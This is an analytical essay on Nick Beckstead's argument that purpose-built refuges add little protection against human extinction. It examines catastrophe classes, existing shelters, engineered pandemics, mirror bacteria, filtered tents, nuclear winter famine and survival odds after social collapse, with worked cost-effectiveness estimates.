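# Beckstead's argument that refuges add little protection against extinction

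## The argument and how it sorts catastrophes

A refuge is a place built to make its occupants especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and help civilization recover afterwards. Civil-defence shelters and government bunkers look similar, but governments build them to save as many citizens as possible or to keep a chain of command working. A refuge is meant for the case in which nearly everyone else dies, and its residents have to prevent extinction (the death of every human being) or bring about a recovery (the return of a technologically advanced civilization) that would otherwise never happen.

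The main argument that refuges add little comes from Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), he examined the catastrophes that other writers had proposed and found very few that only people in purpose-built refuges could survive.

### Who wanted refuges, and why

In a 2007 *Risk Analysis* article, Jason Matheny wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge on Earth. He thought a refuge housing as few as 100 people would make human survival significantly more likely, since the populations of the Americas and Polynesia each began with fewer than 100 founders. Repopulating the planet from so small a group would take thousands of years, but he considered this a small setback compared with extinction.

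Matheny took the figure of 100 from the economist Hanson (2007), who assumed in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that humanity needs about 100 survivors living close to one another. If a disaster could leave the population just above or just below such a threshold, a small group in a well-supplied refuge might determine whether humanity survives.

The most detailed refuge design is by the Swedish philosopher Jebari, in *Existential Risks* (2014). It is an underground refuge far from any city, with about 150 residents aged 18 to 40, indoor farms, a small nuclear reactor and provisions for a few decades. States would draft the residents at random, as for jury duty, quarantine them for some weeks and replace them every year or so. The residents could seal the doors from inside.

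Such a refuge would be a very expensive way to save lives if one counts only its residents, but it might be cost-effective if one also counts future generations. Jebari compared its cost with that of an Ohio-class submarine, about $2 billion for a crew of 155, and said the refuge might cost ten times as much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it costs $2 billion and has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of one day saving humanity. The expected number of residents saved is then 0.0155, at about $130 billion per life. But if humans last ten million years, roughly the average for a successful mammal species, trillions of people may be yet to come. If one counts just one trillion of them, the same $2 billion secures the existence of 100 million people in expectation, at $20 each.

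The comparison depends on how much one values people who do not exist yet and on the one-in-ten-thousand chance. Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis was on the overwhelming importance of the far future, did not dispute the ethics but doubted the estimate of the chance.

Beckstead's paper grew out of a shorter review, about 32 hours of work, that the charity evaluator GiveWell paid him to write. GiveWell's staff responded in February 2014 in *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014), cited here under Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. They found his pessimism persuasive because the world already has a fairly high level of shelter protection and it is hard to imagine a threat that kills everyone except a few people in a bunker. Shelters seemed fairly likely to help only against an engineered pandemic, and even there the staff thought better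 measures were available. Their agreement adds little as an independent check, because GiveWell had commissioned the review and Beckstead later joined its staff. The journal paper, which GiveWell also funded, treated the cobalt bomb as a second possible exception and examined food crises and social collapse at more length.

### Refuges that already exist

Part of the case against building refuges is that the world has some already, mostly by accident. Beckstead counted five kinds, and his figures are now old enough that the dates matter:

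- Switzerland had blast shelters for over 85 percent of its citizens by 1986. A 2011 newspaper report gave a total of 300,000 bunkers, enough for all 7.6 million Swiss with a million places to spare. The communal bunkers held food and basic fuel for four and a half months.
- At least nine countries, among them the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, have bunkers meant to keep a government running. Much about the American ones is secret. In a nuclear attack there might be too little warning for anyone to get inside.
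- Radius Engineering, a private builder, had put up 1,100 shelters by 2010 and estimated that 10,000 people had access to them. It advertised stays of six months to five years. Its competitor Vivos had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by November 2012, and planned for one year of food.
- The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, typically with more than 100 people aboard, who can stay under water for more than 90 days.
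- The advocacy organisation Survival International estimated that there are over 100 isolated peoples, largely uncontacted societies that prefer to be left alone. They know how to live without modern technology, and diseases that spread through a connected world may not reach them.

The five existing kinds of refuge do not all count equally. Most bunkers are normally empty, so, as Jebari pointed out, someone carrying a lethal microbe with a long incubation period could enter with everybody else before anyone noticed. He made the same complaint about Hanson's shelters, a little unfairly, since *Refuge Markets* describes a mine with eighty people always inside and doors that open once every six months. Of the existing kinds, only submarines and isolated peoples are sure to have someone in place when a catastrophe begins without warning, and a submarine crew runs short of food after some months.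 The claim that refuges already exist therefore depends heavily on the isolated peoples. Beckstead thought it would be very hard for a catastrophe to kill all of them, but he was less sure that they would rebuild an industrial civilization.

### A bet with three conditions

Building a refuge, as Beckstead framed it, is a bet that

1. a global catastrophe will occur,
2. the people in the refuge will survive it, and
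3. they will have advantages that let them help civilization recover when people outside could not, at least without their help.

He did not write this as a formula, but the probabilities multiply. For any one catastrophe, the amount by which a refuge lowers the chance of extinction or permanent collapse is

P(catastrophe) × P(refuge survives, given the catastrophe) × P(recovery depends on the refuge, given both).

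Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening this century, a refuge would survive it half the time, and in 2 percent of those cases nobody else could bring about a recovery. The chance of all three is 0.01 percent, or one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). Making the refuge indestructible would only raise this to two basis points, because it would not change the 2 percent chance that recovery depends on the refuge.

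A worse catastrophe makes a refuge more likely to be needed, because it is more likely that nobody outside can rebuild, but it also makes the refuge more likely to fail. A refuge can therefore matter much only in catastrophes severe enough to prevent outsiders from rebuilding but mild enough for the refuge to survive. Beckstead left the likelihood of each catastrophe out of his analysis. He assumed each one had happened and checked whether it fell within this range.

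Hanson's model illustrates how narrow the band may be. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event more severe than *s* is roughly *ks*^(−α), a power law, where *k* is a constant and a smaller α means that very large events are less rare. For deaths in war, α is about 0.41. There are no data on wars that kill almost everyone, so Hanson extended the curve in two ways. The first assumes that people hardly differ in their ability to withstand a disaster, so deaths rise with severity until everyone is dead. On this assumption, he put the chance of a war killing everyone at about one in a thousand per year. A refuge would be pointless, because there is almost no chance that a war's severity would fall near the threshold for killing everyone.

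If people differ a great deal, Hanson set 1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*, where *D* is the number of deaths, *S* the severity and *T* the population beforehand. The number of survivors is *T*²/(*S* + *T*), which shrinks as severity grows but never reaches zero. On this version, an event that leaves fewer than 100 people alive happens about once in 500,000 years. A perfect refuge for 100 people would remove that risk, which is about 0.02% per century. The figure would be higher if survivors were scattered, since Hanson thought many thousands might then be needed. He called the whole analysis very crude, and it is, but although he advocates refuges, they have only a modest role in his calculations, in the one case where they have any.

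### The classes, in order

Beckstead's overkill scenarios include alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in, and physics accidents such as creating "strangelets" (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter on contact). These would kill the people in refuges too, either because a powerful enemy could hunt them down or because nothing would be left to hide in.

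Underkill scenarios leave enough people, resources and skills outside refuges for recovery. Beckstead put earthquakes and hurricanes in this group, openly disagreeing with Hanson, who had included them among the disasters that might call for a refuge. Earthquake deaths have the same exponent as war deaths, 0.41. With an exponent that low, each doubling of severity contributes about 50 percent more expected deaths than the doubling before it, so if the curve continued indefinitely, most earthquake deaths would come from quakes that kill a large share of humanity. Beckstead answered that earthquakes have a physical limit. Rock can store only so much pressure before it breaks, which seems to cap earthquakes not far above magnitude 9.6. A quake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was very far from a global catastrophe. He thought physical limits probably rule out a global hurricane catastrophe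 as well, though he gave no figure.

He is surely right about earthquakes, and Hanson had allowed for this correction. Hanson warned that the exponents hold only over the range of the data, and that his conclusions apply to disasters that keep following the power law at very large sizes. But the correction doesn't extend to wars or plagues, the more worrying disasters on Hanson's list, because the strength of rock has no bearing on them.

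Beckstead gives lasting environmental damage one short paragraph. He includes climate change, gamma-ray bursts and supernovae in this category, arguing that a refuge lets people wait, which does not help if the surface stays hostile. This hardly matters for the stellar events, since ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), estimates that they occur in the Earth's vicinity once every 250 to 500 million years. A possible reply came from the same issue of *Futures*. Its editors, Baum and Tonn (2015), report in *Introduction* that three of the contributors examined surface-independent refuges, which could sustain themselves without any exchange with the Earth's surface. Such refuges might delay extinction for as long as their equipment lasted, but humanity would still need somewhere to recover.

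In sole-survivors scenarios, a period of intense destruction leaves only the people in refuges alive. Advocates had placed much of their hope in these scenarios, and Beckstead agreed that the case for refuges would be compelling if several of them were plausible. He ruled out overkill and underkill scenarios, along with lasting environmental damage. He treated asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear winter separately because they threaten people mainly through hunger. For the immediate effects of nuclear war, he relied on a 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which estimated that an all-out exchange would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of the population on the Russian side within 30 days. That would leave well over a hundred million people alive in the two countries. Conventional war and terrorism seemed even less able to kill everyone quickly. The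 remaining candidates were the cobalt bomb and a pandemic engineered to kill all humans, though the pandemic would still have to reach isolated peoples.

Beckstead was less sceptical of refuges in the last two classes, global food crises and social collapse. Refuges would hold only a tiny share of the world's surviving food, people and skills, but they might still offer something scarce, such as isolation from the fight over food or a group that is already organised when everyone else is scattered. He called it "very doubtful" that people in refuges would be the sole survivors of intense destruction, but only "somewhat doubtful" that they would play a crucial part in recovery from a food crisis or a collapse.

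Summaries tend to omit that difference. Open Philanthropy wrote that a bunker would not stop most extinction threats and that the remaining catastrophes were extremely unlikely to cause extinction, in effect "too big or too small". Baum and Tonn used the same two categories but added that refuges might help in some intermediate catastrophes. The "too big or too small" version covers only overkill and underkill. It omits lasting environmental damage, where people in a refuge may well survive the event itself. More seriously, it omits food crises and social collapse, where Beckstead saw the most promise for refuges.

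### The cobalt bomb

The cobalt bomb is a useful test because it looks like the ideal case for a refuge. The physicist Leó Szilárd described it in 1950 and argued that it could cause human extinction. It would be a nuclear weapon wrapped in ordinary cobalt-59. When the weapon explodes, the casing absorbs neutrons and becomes radioactive cobalt-60, whose half-life of 5.26 years is far longer than that of normal fallout. An attacker who spread enough of it over the planet might kill everyone on the surface.

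Jebari wrote that any nation able to build nuclear weapons could make such a device, and that it would leave an area lethal for about 60 years. He used this example to show why a refuge needs decades of provisions. Cobalt-60 decays slowly enough to support this point. After one year, about as long as the food in most existing shelters lasts, 88 percent of it remains, and after 60 years about one part in 2,700 does. Only a refuge like Jebari's could protect people for long enough. The isolated peoples would have no protection, submarine crews would have to surface, and the Swiss would run out of food in the first winter or so.

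Beckstead doubted both that anyone would have a cobalt bomb and that its fallout would reach everyone. According to an online archive on nuclear weapons, nobody is publicly known to have built one. The British once tried a radioactive tracer in a test, but it failed and they did not repeat it. In a 1950 analysis, the chemist James Arnold was uncertain whether the bomb's casing would absorb the neutrons as intended, and thought the fallout unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everybody. Anders Sandberg, Beckstead's colleague in Oxford, had reached a similar conclusion in unpublished work. The weapon's rarity lowers one term of the product, the chance of the catastrophe. Patchy fallout lowers another, the chance that recovery depends on the refuge, because people would survive in the gaps.

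The evidence against the extinction scenario is limited to an analysis from 1950, a website and an unpublished manuscript, but there is even less evidence for it. In a footnote about the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, Jebari claims only that the bomb would poison "an area". He gives no argument that it would poison the whole Earth, which the extinction scenario requires.

### Catastrophes nobody has thought of, and catastrophes in sequence

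Jebari's main argument for refuges was about unknown dangers, so a list of known ones is a poor answer to it. He borrowed the argument from engineering. When calculations show that a bridge can bear 100 tons, engineers may limit the load to 50 or even 10 because they expect to have missed something. They also add safety barriers that differ from each other as much as possible, each meant to be enough on its own. Lifeboats, for example, are there whatever causes a ship to sink. Failures in complex systems typically come from circumstances that nobody foresaw. Jebari expected some extinction threats, which he called "black swan" events, to arise in the same way, and he proposed refuges as a barrier that works even if nobody has identified the threat.

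Beckstead conceded that he could not prove this wrong. He replied that refuges fail for nearly every known kind of intense destruction, and that it is natural to expect the same of unknown kinds by default. The reasons they fail seem to apply to unknown kinds too, since new dangers will probably also be too destructive, not destructive enough, or dangerous mainly through hunger and collapse.

This is a fair default but a weak induction, because the known scenarios are only those that a few writers have described, and the list has already grown. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Beckstead had a category for man-made pandemics, but he discussed nothing like an organism that also attacks the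 crops and wild food that isolated peoples live on. ÓhÉigeartaigh also considers it plausible that the greatest direct extinction risk comes from technologies nobody has developed yet. If so, the first factor in the product is large for the same catastrophes whose other two factors are unknown.

Still, the lifeboat analogy proves less than Jebari wanted. An extra barrier helps only against a danger that gets past all the others but not the extra one. Humanity's outer barriers are its numbers and its spread over the whole planet, both of which Jebari counted as safety factors. A refuge therefore helps only against dangers that get past both but that people could survive behind rock and sealed doors with stored food. Some unknown dangers will be like that, especially those that travel through air, water or living things. Hostile intelligence and the destruction of the planet are not, and there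 is no obvious way to estimate what proportion of unknown dangers a refuge would protect against.

Beckstead left out compound catastrophes on purpose. A 2009 special issue of *Futures* had included several. In one, the world loses its oil reserves and suffers an avian flu pandemic and a supervolcanic eruption; in another, an asteroid strikes after an engineered pandemic. He observed that the number of such combinations grows very quickly as the list of single catastrophes gets longer, and that each combination is very improbable if its parts are largely independent.

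The chance of two catastrophes striking together depends heavily on whether they are independent. If each has a 1 percent chance of happening in a century and they are independent, the chance that both fall within the same decade is about one in 100,000 per century, or a tenth of a basis point. If one triggers the other in one case out of ten, the chance of both is one in a thousand, a hundred times as high. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers such links realistic, since a catastrophe that interrupts power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable, and a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. Most of the threats in that review could cause a global catastrophe but are unlikely to cause extinction in isolation. Participants at the SHELTER weekend, a later workshop on refuges, also thought that extinction would need several interacting causes.

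Beckstead's argument already covers some second stages, since food crises and social collapse follow from an earlier disaster. It omits a separate, later catastrophe that strikes the survivors of the first. Such a catastrophe could turn an underkill scenario into one where the refuge matters, which makes this the more damaging of the two gaps. ÓhÉigeartaigh still calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats together. The refuge would also have to survive every catastrophe in the sequence, staying closed and stocked long after the first danger seems to have passed. Few existing shelters could do that, since they hold only months or a single year of food.

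## Engineered pandemics, the main exception

Beckstead doubted that any pandemic, natural or engineered, would leave the residents of a refuge as the only people alive. Still, refuges seem better suited to pandemics than to other catastrophes, because a pathogen has to enter a human body to do harm, and walls, distance and clean air can keep it out.

### Reaching everyone

To cause extinction, an engineered pandemic would have to kill every isolated people too. Beckstead quoted the immunologist Peter Doherty, who thought a pandemic was unlikely to end the species because people had survived smallpox, tuberculosis and the great plagues without modern medicine. Those diseases were natural, and an engineered one might be far worse. For engineered diseases, Beckstead argued that it would take a special effort to infect remote groups who refuse contact.

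This protection is weak because many isolated peoples are vulnerable to diseases that people in rich countries resist. They would survive a pandemic only if it never reached them. Beckstead noted that an attacker set on killing everyone could seek them out, or that animals or the environment could carry the disease to them. He mentioned both possibilities in passing and did not estimate how likely either was.

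Murphy (2021), in *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, drew the bolder conclusion from the same facts that biology hardly belongs among the extinction risks. Murphy argued that an engineered pandemic might kill billions, but that a few hundred or a few thousand people in bunkers, submarines and remote places would almost certainly survive. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity specialist, replied that the question was important and did imply that AI matters substantially more. He added that the community has norms against brainstorming biological dangers in public, and asked anyone worried about a particular one to contact him privately.

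Norms against describing the worst biological risks weaken Beckstead's inference from published scenarios. Published scenarios are probably close to complete for earthquakes or asteroids. In biology, the people who know most about the worst cases avoid describing them, so the lack of a published scenario is weak evidence that none exists. Murphy had wondered whether a pathogen might contaminate all the food on the planet, and three years later scientists published a description of roughly that kind of danger.

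### The only people able to rebuild

Beckstead found a weaker claim more plausible. Perhaps isolated peoples would survive the pandemic, but only the residents of refuges could rebuild an advanced civilization. He drew on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued in 2006 that industrial technology depended on a particular set of cultural practices around science and industry. Mokyr thought that if these practices had not developed in Europe, they might never have developed anywhere. If he is right, societies that have avoided advanced technology might survive for a very long time without inventing it. Beckstead thought this might be the best case anyone had proposed for refuges making full recovery from intense destruction more likely.

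Mokyr's view also counts against the refuge. If industry needed a rare combination of circumstances, a hundred people who remember it may fail to recreate it, as Beckstead warned. Their knowledge would have to pass through many generations of small farming communities before there were enough people to use it. A refuge therefore helps most if industrial civilization is hard to invent but easy to copy.

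### The revival of 2022

Interest in refuges returned in January 2022 with Snyder-Beattie and Alley's *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*. The refuge they proposed would avoid the weakness Jebari saw in empty bunkers. Teams would rotate in and out, with extensive tests that can detect even an unknown pathogen, so some people would already be in quarantine whenever a pandemic began. The refuge might also hold supplies for restarting civilization and a laboratory for developing treatments.

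Snyder-Beattie and Alley compared a bunker with a self-sustaining settlement on Mars, which many people expect to reduce biological risk substantially. The same equipment on Earth would be much cheaper and, they argued, give almost the same protection. Snyder-Beattie estimated that each bunker would cost $100–300 million, but based this on a shallow investigation and had no expertise in logistics.

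Snyder-Beattie and Alley believed that most projects on the list could each reduce catastrophic biological risk by about 1 percent or more in relative terms. If that risk is 1 percent over the next century, a 1 percent relative reduction removes one basis point (0.01 percentage points). A single refuge that achieved this for $100–300 million would reduce risk by roughly 3 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. Snyder-Beattie and Alley did not make this calculation, and they did not claim that refuges in particular would achieve the 1 percent reduction.

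Money seemed to be available too. The FTX Future Fund (2022), a new philanthropy financed mainly by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, planned to give away at least $100 million that year and wanted to support shelters against biological weapons, among other projects. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead. His paper had already named engineered pandemics as a possible exception, so the fund's interest in shelters may not reflect a change of mind, and he did not announce one when the fund launched. The fund also told applicants that it had not ranked its areas of interest by priority and that its team disagreed about how to rank them.

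### The SHELTER weekend

In August 2022, about 25 people with a professional interest in shelters met for several days at Wytham Abbey, near Oxford. According to the meeting's report, a shelter that reliably protects even a small group from an extinction-level catastrophe is probably infeasible, for social and political as well as technical reasons. Private "escape hatches" for the rich would probably make things worse by reducing their incentive to prevent a catastrophe and weakening the sense that everyone faces it together.

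The strategies that seemed to get the most support were hardening existing facilities, such as plants that make medicines, and helping relatively isolated communities resist disease on terms those communities choose. The second would turn Beckstead's observation about isolated peoples into a policy.

Years later, in *Biodefense Shelters*, a participant who writes as Vaniver called the weekend a "successful failure" because the group examined an option, found that it had little value and mostly stopped spending on it. Vaniver's reason for seeing little value in a new refuge differed from the report's. Vaniver argued that keeping a disease out is fairly easy, but that remote islanders and the people of North Sentinel Island already do it. Since most of the benefit comes from having the first refuge, another would take the world only from "some to some+1".

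Staffing was a further problem. When Vaniver asked who would live in a shelter or move their family into one, nobody raised a hand. A rota of one-month stays each year would not work, because a proper quarantine might last 40 days. Vaniver's favourite alternative was an island farm run by young people doing national service. Quarantine would take up only about 7 percent of a 19-month tour. Vaniver still guessed that the farm would be worth billionths or trillionths of a "win".

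On this view, a refuge could still speed up recovery. Vaniver thought that refuge survivors who could read the old books and check whether it was safe to leave might repopulate the Earth thousands of years sooner than an isolated tribe would. Speed matters because natural extinction risks continue in the meantime. If, for illustration, these risks come to one in ten thousand per century and a refuge shortens recovery by 5,000 years, it would prevent extinction in about 0.5 percent of the cases in which it was used. But this assumes that the isolated peoples would eventually rebuild without help, which is doubtful if Mokyr is right.

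The "some+1" argument also treats refuges as interchangeable. That is reasonable for diseases that people carry. But if the pathogen is in an island's air and soil, isolation no longer protects the people there, while a sealed building with filtered air still could.

### Mirror bacteria

The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, published in *Science*, came from 38 researchers in ten countries. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many natural predators of bacteria depend on shape too. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that mirror bacteria might therefore escape both, cause fatal infections and spread throughout natural ecosystems. In the worst case, they would infect people, animals and plants, persist in soil and dust, and reach the whole world within several months.

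Isolated peoples avoid other people but breathe the same air as everyone else, so they would have no defence against mirror bacteria. Beckstead mentioned this kind of environmental spread but set it aside. If the worst case is right, only people behind good filters would survive, and mirror bacteria would be a serious example of a catastrophe in which people in refuges are the sole survivors.

It is still unclear whether the worst case is right. Ireland (2026) points out in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror life is still hypothetical, and Kalra and colleagues report expert estimates that it could exist within the next few decades. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop where speakers disagreed about the threat, and one said that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking. They did not know whether mirror organisms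 could survive in nature, whether predators would eat them, or how quickly an immune system would respond. The proceedings record individual views rather than a consensus.

The same unknowns determine whether a refuge would matter. If predators or immune systems can cope with mirror bacteria, many people outside will survive and the refuge is unnecessary. If the bacteria flourish indefinitely, the surface stays deadly and the refuge only delays extinction, as it would after the lasting environmental damage that Beckstead excluded. A refuge would prevent extinction if the bacteria killed everyone outside and then declined, or if the people inside found a way to live with them before supplies ran out.

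### Filtering the air

A Swedish project began in 2022 to build civilizational refuges. By the end of 2024, it had settled on a much simpler design, a plastic tent inside an existing building. Fans push air into the tent through several filters in a row, and the higher pressure inside keeps outside air from leaking in. The designers assumed that a single inhaled bacterium could kill everyone inside and accepted a 1 percent chance per year of letting one through.

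They assumed four people, each needing at most 20 cubic metres of fresh air a day, and doubled that to be safe. For the concentration of bacteria, they took the highest level of ordinary microbes that they could find recorded in dust storms, about 10⁷ viable particles per cubic metre. The calculation is then:

- 4 × 40 m³ × 365 days = 58,400 m³ of air a year, rounded up to 10⁵
- 10⁵ m³ × 10⁷ particles per m³ = 10¹² particles a year
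- 0.01 ÷ 10¹² = 10⁻¹⁴, the share of particles that may pass

Engineers call this a 14-log reduction, one log for each factor of ten. The exact product is 5.8 × 10¹¹ particles, which requires 13.8 logs, so the rounding hardly matters. In tests at Los Alamos, filters used in series to stop plutonium dust achieved an average reduction of 12 logs and a worst case of 10. At 10 logs, about a hundred particles a year would get through. The designers are fairly confident that more filters would close the gap, but they have no test at 14 logs to prove it.

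The tents would be a cheap form of protection if they work. The designers estimated that the materials for six people, including power equipment and a year's food, would cost $46,400, or less than $8,000 per person. They also expected a mirror catastrophe to unfold slowly enough for governments to build shelters after it had begun, so no permanent staff would be needed.

Staying alive outside the tent is harder. A person breathes about 0.8 cubic metres of air an hour, containing some eight million particles at the design concentration. The best protective suit the designers found lets through one particle in 50,000, so the wearer would still inhale about 170 an hour. The designers proposed sterilised tunnels and very short trips, but people would still have to keep power and water running.

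Food is the more serious objection. One critic of the tents argued that some existing antibiotics would still work against mirror bacteria, and that the main danger was damage to ecosystems and harvests, which tents don't protect against. The designers accept that they have not solved the food problem, and they think a few hundred tents would probably save humanity only if the bacteria became much less common after the first few months. This is a narrow set of cases, though wider than the set Beckstead found for ordinary pandemics.

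### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie now directs biosecurity funding at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has renamed itself. Staffed bunkers are not among the "four pillars" of biodefense that he now proposes:

- respirators for the workers who have to leave home
- "biohardening", which turns ordinary homes and offices into clean spaces
- early detection of any pathogen, known or unknown
- medical countermeasures, developed once scientists have identified the threat

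The first three are meant to keep society running until the fourth is ready, and he thinks they might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

Biohardening is the part of this plan most like a shelter. It aims to let untrained people retrofit a building within two weeks and reduce exposure by 3 to 5 logs, far less than 14 logs. At dust-storm concentrations, someone with 5 logs of protection would still inhale about 2,000 particles a day, so the plan depends on either much cleaner outdoor air or bacteria that seldom kill in small numbers. But biohardening could protect whole populations, and the more people survive in their own bedrooms, the less likely recovery is to depend on a refuge.

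Funding follows the same priorities. Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May that year, asked for work on clean air, protective equipment, technical safeguards and policy, and did not mention refuges even among its secondary interests. Those interests did include food production without agriculture, which any long stay indoors would require. Kalra and colleagues put prevention first and would treat countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies", because defence may be impossible once a mirror organism exists. Several American funders have ruled out paying for attempts to create one, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. These priorities fit Beckstead's 2015 conjecture that conventional biosecurity would do more than refuges to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity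 could not recover.

### What a billion dollars might buy

A rough public estimate of what a pandemic bunker would achieve for its cost runs as follows:

0.5 × 0.00269% ÷ $398 million ≈ 0.34 basis points per billion dollars

The 0.00269% is the chance that a biological catastrophe causes extinction between 2031 and 2050. It comes from superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, who put the risk at 0.01% between 2023 and 2100. The $398 million comes from a cost range of $200 million to $20 billion, which includes about 20 years of operation. It is much lower than the middle of that range, about $2 billion, because the method averages benefit per dollar, which gives low-cost outcomes extra weight. At $2 billion, the result falls to 0.07 basis points. The sceptic who made the estimate thought even the superforecasters' risk was probably too high.

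The 0.5 is an assumption, with no evidence behind it, that in half of the pandemics that would otherwise kill everyone, the people in one bunker would survive and rebuild. Beckstead gives a reason to doubt this share, arguing that a catastrophe able to reach every isolated people is likely to overwhelm a refuge as well, or to leave nothing to come back to. If the share is 1 percent instead of 50, the benefit falls to about 0.007 basis points per billion dollars.

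The risk figure is even more contested. Snyder-Beattie has estimated a 1–3% chance, within our lifetimes, of a pandemic that threatens human survival. His estimate and the superforecasters' cover different periods. If our lifetimes last another 60 years and the risk is spread evenly, his implies about 0.33–1% over 20 years, more than a hundred times theirs.

The two estimates also cover different events. A pandemic that threatens survival may still leave people alive outside the bunker, so the 0.5 would now have to include the chance that nobody else could rebuild. Lowering it to 0.01 for that reason, and keeping the cost at $398 million, gives 0.8 to 2.5 basis points per billion dollars. That is still more than the original estimate, because the change divides the refuge's share by fifty, while the experts disagree about the risk by a larger factor.

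## Food crises and social collapse

Filters and sealed doors don't protect people from hunger. Beckstead saw the most promise for refuges in catastrophes where many people survive the initial destruction and then face famine, the collapse of the society that supplied their food, or both.

### Catastrophes that block sunlight

Nuclear wars, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts could all cause a global famine by putting material that blocks sunlight into the upper atmosphere. Burning cities send up soot, volcanoes send up sulphur compounds that scatter light, and impacts throw up dust and soot, as Jehn, Rössler and colleagues explain in *No Place to Hide?* (2026). No rain falls in the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, so smoke there stays for years and spreads around the globe, according to *Public health and nuclear winter*. The surface cools, rainfall drops and harvests shrink.

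The eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 was a mild example. It cooled the world's land by about 1.9 °C the next year and contributed to famines in Europe, India and China. The chance of an eruption at least that large is about one in six per century, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites estimates that the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war is 0.3 to 3 percent per year. A nuclear winter could also be much colder than the year after Tambora. Models that Luisa Rodriguez reviewed for a study of civilizational collapse suggest that a war between the United States and Russia would lower temperatures by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5 to 10 °C in the Southern.

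Beckstead thought extinction might be extremely unlikely whether a catastrophe stopped food production by darkening the sky or by killing many people and wrecking infrastructure. The closest precedent is the eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago. Humans survived it, and their ancestors had survived many similar eruptions over tens of millions of years. Fewer people can hunt or farm today, but technology and coordination are far better, and isolated peoples still live somewhat as the survivors of Toba did. Survivors would also have food left in grain stockpiles, shops and kitchens, as well as livestock, fish and wild animals.

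Past survival is slightly biased evidence, since nobody would exist to study an eruption that had wiped out humanity's ancestors. *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial* (Gutierrez, 2026) reports a *Nature Food* study in which a global nuclear war leaves more than five billion people without enough food. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon described a higher possible toll in a Stanford lecture that October. According to the announcement, *Drell Lecture 2026* (CISAC, 2026), deaths from climate effects and social breakdown could approach the population of the planet, though they are hard to predict. Still, a famine that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave 80 million people alive.

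### A refuge's share of the food

A refuge would add almost nothing to the food that remains. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, estimates that even in September, just before the main harvests, the United States has enough food to feed its whole population for 21 to 22 months. This assumes rations of 2,100 calories a day, little waste and no grain for livestock or biofuel. For about 340 million people, that is roughly 600 million person-years of food. A refuge with ten years of food for 100 people holds 1,000 person-years, or about 1/600,000 of that amount.

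Beckstead thought a refuge might instead help by keeping more than an equal share of food safe for its residents. A town of 1,000 people might have enough food to keep 100 of them alive for the five years until harvests return. If everyone shares equally, the food runs out after six months and they all starve. If they fight over it, perhaps nobody keeps enough to last the five years. The residents of a secret, remote and well-stocked refuge would escape both the pressure to share and the fighting, so they might be the only people who still had food at the end.

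But an armed group could achieve the same by seizing some grain elevators, refusing to share and fighting off everyone else. A single isolated survivalist community could do it too. A refuge is essential only if every such group in the world fails. One commenter on Rodriguez's study doubted that defenders would have a strong advantage, because their desperate attackers would also be armed. This is a good reason to prefer a hidden store to a guarded one, but it doesn't show that every guarded store would fall.

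### Eight hundred thousand survivors

Beckstead thought it extremely likely that a substantial fraction of people would survive a social collapse, and suggested more than 1 in 10,000. With a world population of eight billion, 1 in 10,000 is 800,000 people, and a 100-person refuge would hold 0.0125 percent of them. Most houses, farms, mines and warehouses would remain, so the refuge would also hold a tiny share of the world's materials.

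Rodriguez examined a catastrophe with the same number of survivors, in which a war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99 percent of humanity, destroys much of the infrastructure and cools the climate. She judged it "fairly unlikely" that this would lead to extinction within about a generation. The survivors would have supplies meant for billions of people, which she expected to last for several years or even decades before they spoiled. Meanwhile, they could learn to farm and fish.

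She checked this judgement with a simple calculation. If each of *n* separate groups of survivors independently has a probability *q* of dying out, the probability that all die out is *q*ⁿ. The last column below adds a refuge with a 50 percent chance of surviving, which is not part of her analysis.

| Groups outside the refuge | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out | With the refuge |
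|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% | 0.016% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% | 22% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% | 8% |

The refuge halves the risk in every row, however few people it holds, so its 0.0125 percent share of the survivors understates its value. How much risk it removes depends on how likely the groups outside are to fail. Rodriguez thought a 99 percent chance of failure was too pessimistic for groups of 10,000 and set her upper limit at 90 percent, which leaves almost no risk to halve. Her upper limit of 80 percent for groups of 100,000 leaves much more.

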